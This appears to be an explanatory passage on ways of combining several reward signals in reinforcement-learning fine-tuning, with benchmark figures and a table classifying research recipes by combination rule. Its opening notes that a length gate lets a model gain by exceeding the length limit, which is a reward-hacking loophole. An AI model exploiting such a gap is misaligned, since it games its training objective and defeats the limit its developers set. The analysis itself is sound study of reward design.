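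An overlong description loses the language reward but still earns the other two, so the gate does not strictly enforce the length limit. The model can benefit from exceeding the limit if covering more details raises the weighted sum by more than losing the language reward lowers it.

This recipe improved the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on all three main benchmarks. Accuracy at answering questions from the descriptions rose from 70.0% to 75.0%. An earlier method that focused on these questions reached 82.6%, but its descriptions did worse than the base model's in direct comparisons of quality. They were also longer, averaging 403 tokens compared with 175 for the new recipe.

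The table classifies the recipes by the rule they resemble most.

| Recipe | How it combines scores | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Adds logarithms of the probability of beating a reference | Product |
| Maura-Rivero and colleagues | Adds raw helpfulness to transformed harmlessness | Sum with diminishing returns on one score |
| Zhu and colleagues | Takes the geometric mean of two weighted sums | Product |
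| Liu and colleagues | Adds rewards normalised within each group | Weighted sum |
| Liu and colleagues, with the gate | Counts length only for correct answers | Sum containing a product |
| Gao and colleagues, with GRPO | Takes the geometric mean of 0–1 scores | Product |
| Gao and colleagues, with GDPO | Takes a soft minimum of normalised scores | Softened max-min |
| Ye and colleagues | Adds normalised rewards, with a gate on length | Weighted sum with a gate |

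None of these recipes uses the plain minimum. They come from research experiments, not from descriptions of how companies train their commercial models. NVIDIA and Apple, for instance, used other organisations' open models, so their papers do not show how either company combines rewards in its own products.
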